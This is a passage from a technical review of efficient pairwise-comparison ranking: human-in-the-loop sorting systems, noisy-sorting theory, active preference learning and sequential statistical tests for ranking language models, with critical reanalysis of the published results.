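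Dodgersort combines this network's predictions with those of Elo, a Bradley–Terry model and, for up to 300 images, a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The system answers a comparison automatically if the two images' likely score ranges don't overlap, if the Gaussian process is confident enough, or if at least three of the models agree with sufficient combined confidence. It applies stricter thresholds to images near the top of the ranking, where errors tend to matter most.

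It also distinguishes two reasons for uncertainty. The models may have too few answers to predict an outcome, in which case another answer would help. Or the two images may be so similar that people would disagree, and more answers would not make the outcome predictable.

Averaged over three datasets, Dodgersort needed 80 human answers for 30 images, 147 for 50 and 400 for 100, while EZ-Sort needed 90, 144 and 475. Dodgersort therefore needed 11% fewer answers for 30 images and 16% fewer for 100, the two figures in the abstract, but 2% more for 50. Participants ranked only 30 images per dataset, so the counts for larger sets probably come from simulations.

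### What automatic answers cost in accuracy

Dodgersort's most informative test used photographs of faces with known ages. A script generated the "human" answers from the true ages, so they contained no errors. An ordinary merge sort with these answers would recover the correct order, except among faces of the same age. Any other errors in the EZ-Sort or Dodgersort rankings therefore come from automatic answers.

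| Faces | EZ-Sort, tau | Pairs in wrong order | Dodgersort, tau | Pairs in wrong order | Extra human answers for Dodgersort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.736 | 13% | 0.812 | 9% | 24 |
| 100 | 0.671 | 16% | 0.844 | 8% | 72 |
| 200 | 0.695 | 15% | 0.794 | 10% | 50 |
| 300 | 0.698 | 15% | 0.747 | 13% | 91 |

Dodgersort was more accurate at every size, but here it used more human answers than EZ-Sort. Park and colleagues say that it gained 5 to 20 times as much ranking information from each additional answer as random labelling, although the figure for 50 faces was only 1.9. They counted how many wrongly ordered pairs Dodgersort corrected for each additional answer and assumed, without testing random labels, that a random label would correct at most one.

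Any sorting algorithm settles more than one pair per answer, because it infers most of the order. For 100 faces, Dodgersort corrected about 428 pairs with its 72 extra answers, or 5.9 pairs per answer. If EZ-Sort used 467 human answers in this test, as it had for 100 faces before, a developer could have switched off the automatic answers and run an ordinary merge sort with at most 106 more human answers. That would have corrected all of the roughly 814 wrongly ordered pairs, or at least 7.7 per extra answer.

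Park and colleagues also removed parts of Dodgersort one at a time and ranked 200 images from each of four datasets. Removing the neural network changed tau by between +0.17 and +0.24 and added between 251 and 411 human answers. In their table, they define a positive change in tau as an improvement over the full system, but in the text they describe the same figures as a drop in accuracy and call the network critical.

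The table's definition makes more sense, because the text also describes negative changes as drops when it discusses other components, and both signs can't mean the same thing. We would also expect a large improvement if people took over nearly all the answers. Park and colleagues estimate that the full system needs roughly 920 to 1,070 human answers for 200 images. Adding the 411 extra answers for the face dataset brings this close to or above 1,345, the most that an ordinary merge sort would need. With error-free answers, tau should then be close to 1. The full system scored 0.794 in the earlier face test, and adding the reported change of 0.214 gives 1.008. Tau can't exceed 1, so the two tests can't have used exactly the same run, but the sum is close to the expected value.

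On this reading, the neural network saves labour but makes the ranking substantially less accurate. Park and colleagues estimate that a person takes between 5 and 30 seconds to judge a pair, so the 411 answers saved on the face dataset would have taken between 34 minutes and 3.4 hours. But about 2,100 more pairs, or 11% of all pairs, are in the wrong order. A developer who needs a rough ranking might accept that, but the time saved would not justify the errors in a medical reference ranking that others will use for years.

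The other components show the same pattern. In all 16 combinations of component and dataset, tau rose and fell with the number of human answers. Because the tests never hold that number constant, they can't show whether a component makes better use of human work.

### Surprise-Guided MergeSort

A test with a fixed budget avoids this problem. The same team ran one in June 2026 (Park, Chung and Jang, *Surprise-Guided MergeSort*), using three datasets of images and three of sentence pairs ranked by similarity. Each method had a budget of 600 human answers. A full sort of 200 images needs at least 1,246 answers in the worst case, so the computer had to supply much of the order.

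The system starts from quality scores that the language model Qwen-3.5 gives each item. It then runs merge sort and calculates a "surprise" score for each comparison, which is high if the model's confidence is low, the items' Elo scores are close or the model's repeated ratings disagree. People answer the surprising comparisons, and the system decides the rest. If the model's answers match people's on less than 70% of an initial sample, the system switches to Active Elo, which has people compare items with similar Elo scores.

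Surprise-Guided MergeSort reached an average tau of 0.711, compared with 0.641 for Active Elo on its own. Choosing pairs at random gave 0.668, so Active Elo was a weak baseline. The strongest competitor averaged 0.681 and did better than Surprise-Guided MergeSort on two of the three text datasets. It uses the network of earlier comparisons to find the most informative next pair. Park and colleagues ran each test only once, with simulated raters who made random errors, so small differences may be due to chance.

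Much of EZ-Sort's lead over ordinary Active Elo may come from better starting scores rather than from sorting. On a dataset of artificially distorted images, the model's agreement with people fell below 70% and EZ-Sort switched to Active Elo, without sorting or answering any pairs automatically. It still beat ordinary Active Elo by 0.062, close to its average lead of 0.072 on the other five datasets. Park and colleagues attribute the lead on the distorted images to better starting scores.

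Park and colleagues describe up to 535 further comparisons per dataset as inferred by transitivity and conclude that the method nearly doubles the information from each human answer. However, the system also settles some comparisons by guessing from Elo scores or the existing order. The count was exactly 535 on three very different datasets because it had reached a limit set by the method's settings, so it doesn't show how many comparisons were safe to automate. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how many of the automated answers were correct.

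### What agreement between raters can show

When real people used these methods, there was usually no true order to check against, so the studies reported agreement between raters. The table gives each method's ICC from rankings of 30 images.

| Images | Classification | Sorting | EZ-Sort | Dodgersort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, by quality | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Historical photographs, by date | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
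| Photographs, by visual appeal | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faces, by age | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | not tested |

The evidence for Dodgersort is weaker than this table suggests. For the retinal scans and historical photographs, the results for the older methods are identical to those in the EZ-Sort paper, which used three expert raters. Park and colleagues report five annotators for the Dodgersort study, so the comparison may involve different people. The Dodgersort study's own figures also fit three raters better than five. Its average rank correlation on the retinal scans was 0.86, which implies an ICC of 0.95 with three raters and 0.97 with five.

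A more basic problem is that EZ-Sort and Dodgersort use the same CLIP order for every rater, and at least some of their automatic answers will also be the same. These answers become part of each person's ranking, so two rankings can agree on pairs that neither person judged.

This effect could be large. Suppose the computer divides 30 images into three groups of ten and answers every comparison between groups. If three raters then ordered the images within each group by tossing coins, their rankings would have an average correlation of 0.89 and an ICC of 0.96, which is higher than any figure in the table except those for faces. EZ-Sort uses three groups for the retinal scans but leaves many comparisons between groups to people, so the real effect must be smaller. EZ-Sort gave a lower ICC than ordinary sorting on the historical photographs, so the shared help doesn't always raise agreement.

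Studies of text annotation found a related effect when people saw a machine's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. When the interface highlighted a language model's suggestions in advance, the share of those suggestions that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. The workers felt more confident but didn't become faster.

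Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences agreed more often than those who started from nothing. Starting from nothing took almost 1.7 times as long, and the study found that using the program caused no loss of quality. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reached a less favourable conclusion. When a corrected machine analysis differed from one that people had written and checked, judges who didn't know where each came from preferred the human one about 60% of the time.

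The model's answers affect EZ-Sort's result even if raters never see them, so hiding them wouldn't solve the problem. Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without any machine output by having two people annotate each sentence from scratch and two others check one version each. For ranking, the equivalent would be to have two people sort the same images without automatic answers, each from a different random starting order.

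Even that would measure only how well people agree. The accuracy of the automatic answers needs a separate test, and the simplest is to show people a random sample of the pairs the computer answered, without revealing its choices. If about 15% of the automatic answers are wrong, a sample of 100 pairs would estimate the error rate to within about 7 percentage points. An expert would need five minutes to judge them at three seconds per pair, the pace in the brain-scan study.

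## Sorting repeatedly when answers are noisy: Just Sort It

People answer some pairs wrongly even when no model is involved, and a sorting algorithm treats those answers as if they were right. Inserting an item into a ranked list of 31 takes five answers. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so about two insertions in five go wrong. The size of the error depends mostly on when the first mistake happens. The item lands ten places from its true position on average if the first mistake is on the first question, but only one place off if it is on the fifth. Averaged over all positions and errors, the item lands 1.9 places off, and more than half of that comes from mistakes on the first question.

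SeqRank's tree is more sensitive to wrong answers, because a single win places a new item above everything before it. Suppose the tree holds 50 items and a newcomer of middling quality wrongly beats the best one. SeqRank then ranks the newcomer above all 50, which creates about 25 false pairs. The newcomer also becomes the defender, so correct answers produce false pairs too. The next item that rightly beats the newcomer is also ranked first, above about 12 better items.

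### Errors between near-equals

These examples assume that a person is as likely to misjudge an easy pair as a hard one. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap in scores grows. The next table compares the two assumptions for items whose scores are 0.2 apart. "Expected shift" is the chance of an error multiplied by the distance between the items, because a wrong answer moves an item roughly that far.

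| Places apart | Error rate, Bradley–Terry | Expected shift | Error rate, constant | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.45 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.3 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.2 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.002 | 10% | 5.0 |

Bradley–Terry noise mixes up neighbours far more often than a constant error rate does, but swapping two neighbours does little harm. With a constant error rate, the most damaging mistakes are as likely as the trivial ones, and they do more damage in longer lists.

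Human errors probably lie in between. People disagree mostly about close pairs, but they can click the wrong image by accident on any pair. LiRE's test with up to 30% of preferences reversed used the same error rate for every pair, so it was harsher on long lists than Bradley–Terry noise would have been.

### The price of a perfect ranking

Most theory on noisy sorting assumes a constant error rate because it is simpler to analyse. If repeated questions get independent answers, asking each question in an ordinary sort about $\log n$ times and taking the majority answer gives the right ranking with high probability, but this takes on the order of $n (\log n)^2$ answers.

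Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal showed in 1994 that a number of comparisons proportional to $n \log n$ is enough. Their algorithm inserts items one at a time using a binary search that can backtrack. Before narrowing the search, it checks that the new item belongs in the current part of the list, and if it doesn't seem to, the algorithm returns to a larger part. An early mistake then adds a few extra questions instead of sending the item to the wrong end of the list.

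The exact multiple of $n \log n$ remained unknown for almost three decades. With 10% errors, the best results put it between 1.88 and 6.21. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Yuzhou Gu and Yinzhan Xu closed the gap. For an error rate $p$, the number of answers needed for large $n$ is

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

where $I(p)$, the most information in bits that one noisy answer can carry, equals $1 - p\log_2\frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$.

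The first term is the number of comparisons needed to find the order. A ranking contains about $n \log_2 n$ bits, and each answer supplies at most $I(p)$ of them. The second term is the number needed to verify the order. Even someone given the correct ranking must compare each pair of neighbours enough times that all $n-1$ checks are likely to succeed. Gu and Xu proved that the two terms add, so no algorithm can use the same answers for both finding and verifying the order.

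The table lists values of the formula. The last column gives the minimum for methods that use only binary insertion, which also follows from their results.

| Error rate | Finding the order | Making sure | Total, times $n\log_2 n$ | Binary insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.40 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 2.67 |
| 25% | 5.30 | 1.26 | 6.56 | 7.82 |
| 40% | 34.4 | 8.5 | 43.0 | 51.5 |

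Binary insertion needs more comparisons because the system has to check each new item against both of its neighbours, and later insertions put other items between many of the pairs it has checked. Gu and Xu's own algorithm is closer to quicksort. It sorts a small sample of the items, uses noisy binary search to assign the others to the gaps between them, and then carefully sorts the items in each gap.

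For 100 items, the formula gives about 1,500 answers at 10% error and 4,400 at 25%. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size. At 25% error, a perfect ranking takes nearly as many answers as asking about all 4,950 pairs once. Developers who can collect repeated answers can use them without a new algorithm. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) keeps an ordinary sort and repeats each comparison until it is statistically settled.

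### When asking again changes nothing

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study persistent errors, which can't be removed by repeating a question. They assume that each answer is right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, independently of the answers about other pairs. Since only one unreliable answer directly compares any two neighbouring items, an algorithm can't be expected to recover the exact order.

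The natural substitute is the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the most likely one if every answer has the same chance of being right. For arbitrary answers, finding it is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Braverman and Mossel proved that random noise makes the problem easier. With high probability, the best ranking has two properties:

$$\sum_i |\sigma(i) - \pi(i)| = O(n), \qquad \max_i |\sigma(i) - \pi(i)| = O(\log n)$$

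Here $\pi(i)$ is the true position of item $i$ and $\sigma(i)$ is its position in the ranking. The first property means the average item is off by a constant number of places, however long the list is. The second means the worst-placed item is off by a multiple of $\log n$.

Items stay so close to their true places that an algorithm can insert them one at a time and re-optimise only locally. One version gives the same guarantees with on the order of $n \log n$ answers. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) later proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate.

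The constants are too large for the guarantees to be much use for short lists. At 10% error, the proof limits the average displacement to about 51 places, but a random order of 100 items has an average displacement of only 33. The running time is also impractical, since it is a power of $n$ whose exponent grows as $\gamma^{-4}$, which is 39 at 10% error and 256 at 25%, before further constants. Later algorithms are much faster. The one in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) achieves both rates in time proportional to $n \log n$ for any error rate below 25%.

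### One run of quicksort

All these algorithms are designed to resist errors. Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, asked how well plain quicksort does without such protection.

Quicksort always finishes, even if the answers form cycles, because each split leaves smaller groups. Whatever the answers are, it never compares the same pair twice, and with high probability it needs at most a constant multiple of $n \log n$ answers. Noise can even reduce the number needed. If people answered at random, most splits would be nearly even, and quicksort would need about $n \log_2 n$ answers instead of its usual $1.39\, n \log_2 n$.

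Errors do affect the ranking, and Maystre and Grossglauser limit how much. If $E$ is the set of pairs that people judged wrongly, the total displacement is at most

$$2\sum_{(i,j)\in E} |i-j|$$

A wrong answer about two items ten places apart therefore adds at most 20 to the total, however many other pairs the system inferred from it. The misplaced item moves about ten places, and the items it passes move one place each.

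With a constant error rate, this limit is not reassuring, because quicksort compares many distant items. In the first split of 100 items, a 10% error rate sends about ten items to the wrong side, and they are on average a third of the list away from the item used to split it. In a list twice as long, those distances would double.

Bradley–Terry noise makes such errors rare. Maystre and Grossglauser assume that the gaps between neighbouring scores are random, with the same average size throughout the ranking. There are $\lambda$ items per unit of score on average, so a higher $\lambda$ means that items are closer together and answers are noisier. With high probability, one run of quicksort then gives a total displacement of at most a constant multiple of $\lambda^2 n$, and no item is more than a constant multiple of $\lambda \log n$ places from its true position.

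For a fixed $\lambda$, these rates match those of Braverman and Mossel's specially designed algorithm. No method that asks about each pair at most once can reduce the total below a multiple of $n$, even if it asks about every pair. Quicksort can still be worse by a constant factor.

The proof of the second limit uses Nir Ailon's theorem that, under Bradley–Terry noise, quicksort ranks A above C exactly as often as A would beat C in a direct comparison. This holds whether or not anyone compared the two, so an implied pair is as reliable as a direct answer.

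We can check this with three items whose values of $e^u$ are 3, 2 and 1. A beats C directly 75% of the time. If quicksort splits the items around A or C, the person compares A and C directly. If it splits them around B, there are three possibilities:

- A beats B and B beats C, with probability $\tfrac35 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{6}{15}$. The system infers that A is better than C.
- B beats A and C beats B, with probability $\tfrac25 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{2}{15}$. The system infers that C is better than A.
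- A and C land on the same side of B, with probability $\tfrac{7}{15}$, and the person compares them directly.

The inference is therefore right six times out of eight, which is again 75%. The two rates match because odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model: 3 to 2 for A over B, times 2 to 1 for B over C, gives 3 to 1 for A over C. With other kinds of noise, they can differ.

Ailon's theorem also gives a tighter bound than Maystre and Grossglauser's proof. The expected number of wrongly ordered pairs in quicksort's ranking is the sum of the error rates of all pairs, which under their assumptions is at most $\lambda n \ln 2$. The total displacement is at most twice the number of wrong pairs, so it averages at most about $1.39\,\lambda n$. With $\lambda = 5$, this limits the average displacement to seven places per item, compared with 60 from the formula in their proof. The tighter bound also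 explains why, as they noticed, displacement in their simulations seemed to grow in proportion to $\lambda$ and not to $\lambda^2$.

### Keeping the answers and discarding the rankings

One run leaves many neighbours in the wrong order, so Maystre and Grossglauser sort repeatedly. Quicksort chooses its splitting items at random and people's answers vary, so a second run usually gives a different ranking. They first combine the runs by majority, checking which item in each pair ranks higher in most runs and then ordering the items by the number of pairs they win. They prove that a multiple of $\lambda^2 (\log n)^5$ runs is enough to put all but a vanishing share of items in exactly the right place.

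This result describes a growth rate and is little help in estimating practical budgets. The total number of answers is a constant multiple of $n (\log n)^6$. Even ignoring the constant, this is smaller than the number of pairs only for lists of more than about 70 million items.

The method they recommend for practical use is simpler:

1. Sort the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, even if that cuts off the last sort.
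2. Discard all the rankings and keep only the answers.
3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and rank the items by their scores.

In their simulations, the model fit gave better rankings than the majority method, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

Just Sort It uses transitivity only to choose which questions to ask. A wrong answer enters the data once, and other answers about the same items can outweigh it in the model. SeqRank and LiRE instead turn implied pairs into training data, so one wrong answer can add dozens of false examples.

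Sorting chooses useful questions because it concentrates on close pairs. Without errors, quicksort compares two items $k$ places apart with probability $2/(k+1)$. It always compares neighbours, but compares items nine places apart only 20% of the time and items 99 places apart 2% of the time. Random selection is equally likely to compare any of these pairs. Repeated sorting thus collects several answers about nearly every pair of neighbours, plus a few about distant pairs that link distant parts of the scale.

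Separate runs don't depend on each other, so ten people could each do one at the same time. But their answers would then reflect differences in taste as well as random error, and the fitted scores would describe the group.

### Tests against random and information-based choice

The main alternative to sorting is to calculate which question would be most informative. Smith (2016), in *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons*, describes a version for a constant error rate. The computer keeps a set of candidate rankings that fit the answers so far and asks about the pair on which the candidates are most evenly divided. After each answer, it keeps the candidates that match and replaces some of the others. It stops when all the candidates are identical.

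Maystre and Grossglauser tested three rules of this general kind, along with random choice. Uncertainty sampling asks about the two items with the closest estimated scores. The other two rules are Bayesian, so they also track how uncertain each score is. One chooses the pair expected to reduce overall uncertainty most, and the other chooses the pair whose own estimates are expected to change most. They also tried merge sort in place of quicksort. In very long lists, quicksort needs 39% more comparisons than merge sort, though they state this as merge sort needing 39% fewer. For 200 items, merge sort needs about 18% fewer.

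The first test used 200 simulated items with $\lambda = 5$ and Bradley–Terry noise, repeated ten times. Every method did much better than random choice. The Bayesian rules did best at all budgets, uncertainty sampling did almost as well, and the two sorting methods were slightly behind. Unlike sorting, the competing methods have a setting that strongly affects their results. Maystre and Grossglauser reported those results at the best value found afterwards, an advantage that a real project wouldn't have.

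The second test used real preferences from 5,000 people, who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi from a collection of 100. This gave 225,000 comparisons. Each time a method selected a pair, it received one of the recorded answers for that pair at random, so the noise came mostly from differences between people. After about 1,000 answers, sorting's results were indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian rules. Uncertainty sampling got steadily worse as the budget grew, because it kept returning to a small set of pairs whose order was almost impossible to determine.

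The third test was much larger, with 6,120 animated images that website visitors had compared by how well they expressed happiness. The recorded answers were too sparse to reuse, so Maystre and Grossglauser fitted a Bradley–Terry model and generated new answers from it. After a million answers, enough for about 11 quicksorts, displacement was 14% higher with random choice than with quicksort and 23% higher than with merge sort. Merge sort needed about half as many answers as random choice to reach a given accuracy. The Bayesian rules were too slow to run here. A simplified form of uncertainty sampling, which compared each item with its nearest neighbours, had more than five times the displacement of random choice.

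In these results, speed is the strongest argument for sorting. The table gives the time in seconds to choose one question on the server they used.

| Method | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.05 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Bayesian, overall uncertainty | 0.3 | 40 | stopped after 10 hours |
| Bayesian, change in two items | 0.9 | 71 | stopped after 10 hours |
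| Sorting or random choice | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

With 100 items, a delay of 0.3 seconds hardly matters to a judge who takes three seconds to compare a pair. A developer with a small collection and expensive experts could reasonably choose a Bayesian rule, which did slightly better in the first test. With a thousand items, the judge would spend most of the session waiting, at least on 2017 hardware.

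The tests also favour methods that fit a Bradley–Terry model, because the "true" ranking in the sushi test was itself a Bradley–Terry fit to all the answers. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by setting aside 10% of the human comparisons and counting how many each ranking gets wrong.

Bergström and colleagues' selection method, GURO, also uses the content of the items, which sorting ignores. It predicts scores from features, such as those an image model extracts, and prioritizes pairs whose outcome is uncertain both because the model has little data and because the items are similar. One established Bayesian rule avoids pairs on which people tend to disagree, even though close pairs need several answers before their order is clear. In a simulation with 200 X-ray images, its ranking stopped improving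 early. Bergström and colleagues don't compare GURO with any sorting method, so their results don't show how much using features would improve on repeated sorting.

### Tournaments and other newer rules

In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) compared six procedures for listening tests. They simulated 8, 16 or 32 sounds with true quality scores between 0 and 5. In each comparison, the simulated listener perceives each sound's quality with a normally distributed error, whose size differs between sounds, and picks the sound that seems better. Sounds of similar quality are therefore easier to confuse. The simulation then reverses the choice with a fixed probability between 10% and 40%, to represent slips that are equally likely for every pair.

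The six procedures were random choice, repeated knockout tournaments, a Swiss tournament, tree selection (a modified knockout), a Bayesian rule called Hybrid-MST, and the team's own Sort-MST. In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs items with similar results so far. Sort-MST keeps a running Elo score for each item and, in every round, selects a set of close pairs that links all the items. Webb and Picinali fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers from all six procedures.

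Sort-MST gave the most accurate rankings, and Hybrid-MST gave the most reliable scores. Knockout tournaments did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. The Swiss tournament and Sort-MST could do better than the Bayesian rule in the noisier conditions. Webb and Picinali suggest that unreliable answers make the rule worse at predicting which question will be informative. That is plausible here because errors in comparing very different sounds are almost impossible under a Bradley–Terry model, but occur at least 10% of the time in the simulation.

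They call Sort-MST and the Swiss tournament sorting methods, but neither is a sorting algorithm like quicksort or merge sort, which they didn't test. They also ran up to 15 times as many comparisons as there are pairs, or 7,440 for 32 sounds, so many of the results are for settings where nobody is trying to save comparisons.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of noise in simulations of teachers comparing pupils' work. The simulations used 5 to 25 items and normally distributed noise, without reversed answers. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked best at low and moderate noise. At the highest level, where the noise was two-thirds as large as the spread in ability, a rule designed to separate the items' scores did better. With 15 items and 450 answers, the uncertainty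 rule covered only 49% of the available pairs. The paper doesn't include a sorting algorithm either.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) make the most direct claim against quicksort in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They simulated 100 items with normally distributed values and noise that follows the Elo curve, so errors are mainly between similar items. They also allowed ties, which have a one-third chance between equal items and become less likely as the items get further apart.

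Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's best method, Swiss InfoGain, is a Swiss tournament that favours pairs in which each item's predicted chance of winning is close to 50%. They report that it estimated the true values better than any other method limited to few comparisons. It even beat two methods that used all 4,950 pairs and had estimates that correlated with the true values at about 0.96.

It isn't clear how many answers this took. They say the methods with limited budgets used around 550 comparisons, but they report an average of just under 2,500 for Swiss InfoGain in a second experiment, also with 100 items. The published pseudocode doesn't resolve this, because as printed it compares every pair in every round.

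The larger number seems more likely, because a correlation of 0.96 from only 550 answers would be very surprising. By a rough calculation, reaching that correlation with this spread of values requires about 35 evenly matched comparisons per item, or nearly 1,800 in total, even if the values of all the opponents were already known.

The Bradley–Terry baseline was also weak. It used random pairs, and its fitting procedure stopped after 20 small steps, which left the scores well short of the best fit at 550 answers. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that the baseline needed more than 17,500 answers to overtake Swiss InfoGain.

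Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tried quicksort, citing Maystre and Grossglauser, but left it out of their figures because the results were much poorer. Their version gave each item a Borda score, based on counting wins, after every sort, whereas Maystre and Grossglauser fit a model to all the answers. A budget of 550 comparisons is also too small for one average quicksort of 100 items, which takes 648. So the experiment doesn't show that repeated sorting with a model fit is worse than a Swiss tournament, and none of these newer simulations compares the two.

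Stopping a sort early is a serious problem for methods that use its output directly. Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, had a language model compare search results to find the best ten out of 100. The noise came from the model's inconsistency, as it changed its preference on 20.6% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two documents. They asked about each pair in both orders, which took two calls to the model, and scored the top ten from 0 to 100.

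Heapsort scored 9 after 250 calls, far below the original search results' 49, because it had not yet finished moving the best documents to the top. After 500 calls it scored 68, the best result for that number of calls. After 300 calls, a tournament method designed for noisy answers scored 66, compared with 56 for the best sorting algorithm. With only 100 or 150 calls, quicksort was ahead, 56 to 30.

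This problem affects Maystre and Grossglauser's method less, because the method still uses the answers from an unfinished sort to fit the model. But if a developer can complete only part of one sort, there will be very few answers about some items, and fitting the model can't make up for the missing answers.

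## Ranking language models with statistically tested comparisons

Maystre and Grossglauser spread their answers over many pairs and combine them with a fitted model. A developer can instead run a single sort and keep asking about each pair until the winner is clear. This suits leaderboards of language models, where each answer is one person's choice between two models' responses to one prompt. The better model often loses on a single prompt, so each comparison in the sort is a statistical test on many answers.

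### Merge sort with repeated questions

In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) worked out how many answers such a sort needs. They assume independent answers, strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, which caps A's lead over C at the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, where a lead is the win rate minus 50%. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time by transitivity and at most 80% of the time by the triangle inequality. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions.

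For $n$ items, their method guarantees, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, that any item ranked above another beats it at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method may misorder two nearly equal items, but under this guarantee it won't place an item above one that beats it more than 55% of the time.

The basic version is a merge sort that repeats each question until one item is clearly ahead or the number of answers reaches a limit. Every merge can add a small error, and each item goes through about $\log_2 n$ merges, so each merge must add no more than $\varepsilon/\log_2 n$. For 100 items, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 1% chance of failure, the limit for one close pair is about 128,000 answers.

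A faster version ranks a random sample of items, called anchors, and then uses noisy binary search to place the others in the gaps between them, as Gu and Xu's later algorithm does. The number of answers grows as

$$\frac{n \log n\,(\log\log n)^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

which is close to the minimum of order $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$. If the win probabilities could be anything at all, the number would have to grow as $n^2$. But the method uses $n/(\log n)^3$ anchors, and with base-2 logarithms that is less than one until there are about 980 items. No leaderboard discussed here is nearly that long. The main experiments of Falahatgar and colleagues tested only their companion method for finding the single best item.

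### Evidence that a tester can check after every answer

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, by Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, presents a more practical test. It has to solve a common problem with repeated testing. If a tester runs an ordinary significance test after every answer and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false positive rises well above 5%, because each additional check could pass by luck.

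An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on model A at odds that would be fair if the two models were equally good. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The tester can therefore check the measure after every answer, stop when it reaches 20, and wrongly declare A better at most 5% of the time.

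The Google method runs two e-processes for each pair, one betting on A and the other on B, and stops when either reaches $1/\alpha$. If the gambler bets as though the favourite wins a share $\nu$ of the answers, each win multiplies the money by $2\nu$ and each loss by $2(1-\nu)$. With $\nu = 0.75$, these factors are 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose people prefer A in every answer except the third:

| Answer | Preferred model | Evidence for A | Evidence for B |
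|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | A | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| 6 | A | 3.80 | 0.05 |
| 8 | A | 8.54 | 0.01 |
| 10 | A | 19.22 | 0.003 |
| 11 | A | 28.83 | 0.001 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test stops after 11 answers and declares A better. Without the one loss, it would have stopped after eight.

In practice, the method estimates $\nu$ from the answers so far. If the better model's true win rate is $\mu$ and the bets match it, the average number of answers is roughly

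$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu\ln(2\mu) + (1-\mu)\ln\big(2(1-\mu)\big)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives about 23 answers at a win rate of 75%, 150 at 60%, 600 at 55% and 15,000 at 51%. The pairs that need the most answers are often neighbours in the ranking, and a sort has to compare neighbours.

### Choosing prompts that separate the models

Some prompts provide more evidence than others about which model is better. Suppose a test uses two equally important prompts, and people prefer model A's response 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so its average win rate is 75%. Evidence that A is better grows fastest when the test uses the first prompt 58% of the time.

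Using the first prompt more often than intended would normally exaggerate A's win rate. The method corrects for this by multiplying both measures of evidence by each prompt's intended share divided by its actual share, which is 0.86 for the first prompt and 1.20 for the second. In this example, choosing prompts this way reduces the number of answers needed by about 9% when the permitted error rate is very low. There would be no reduction if people preferred A at the same rate on every prompt.

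The tester doesn't know which model is better, so the method mixes the best plan for A with the best plan for B in proportion to the evidence for each. The preference rates are also unknown, so a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, estimates them from the prompt text and a sample of earlier results. Bad estimates slow the test, but the correction keeps the error limit valid.

Guided selection had a modest benefit for individual model pairs. It needed fewer answers than random selection on 57% of pairs in two datasets and 59% in the third, compared with the 50% expected if it had no benefit. In the full ranking experiments, the guidance cost 2 to 10 cents for each answer it saved. That is cheap compared with most human answers, although the Skywork project's least expensive ones also cost 10 cents.

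### Dividing the error allowance

The sorting algorithm, either quicksort or merge sort, treats each test as a single comparison. It selects a pair, the test collects answers and returns a winner, and the algorithm uses that result to choose the next pair. If the same pair comes up again, the system reuses the earlier result.

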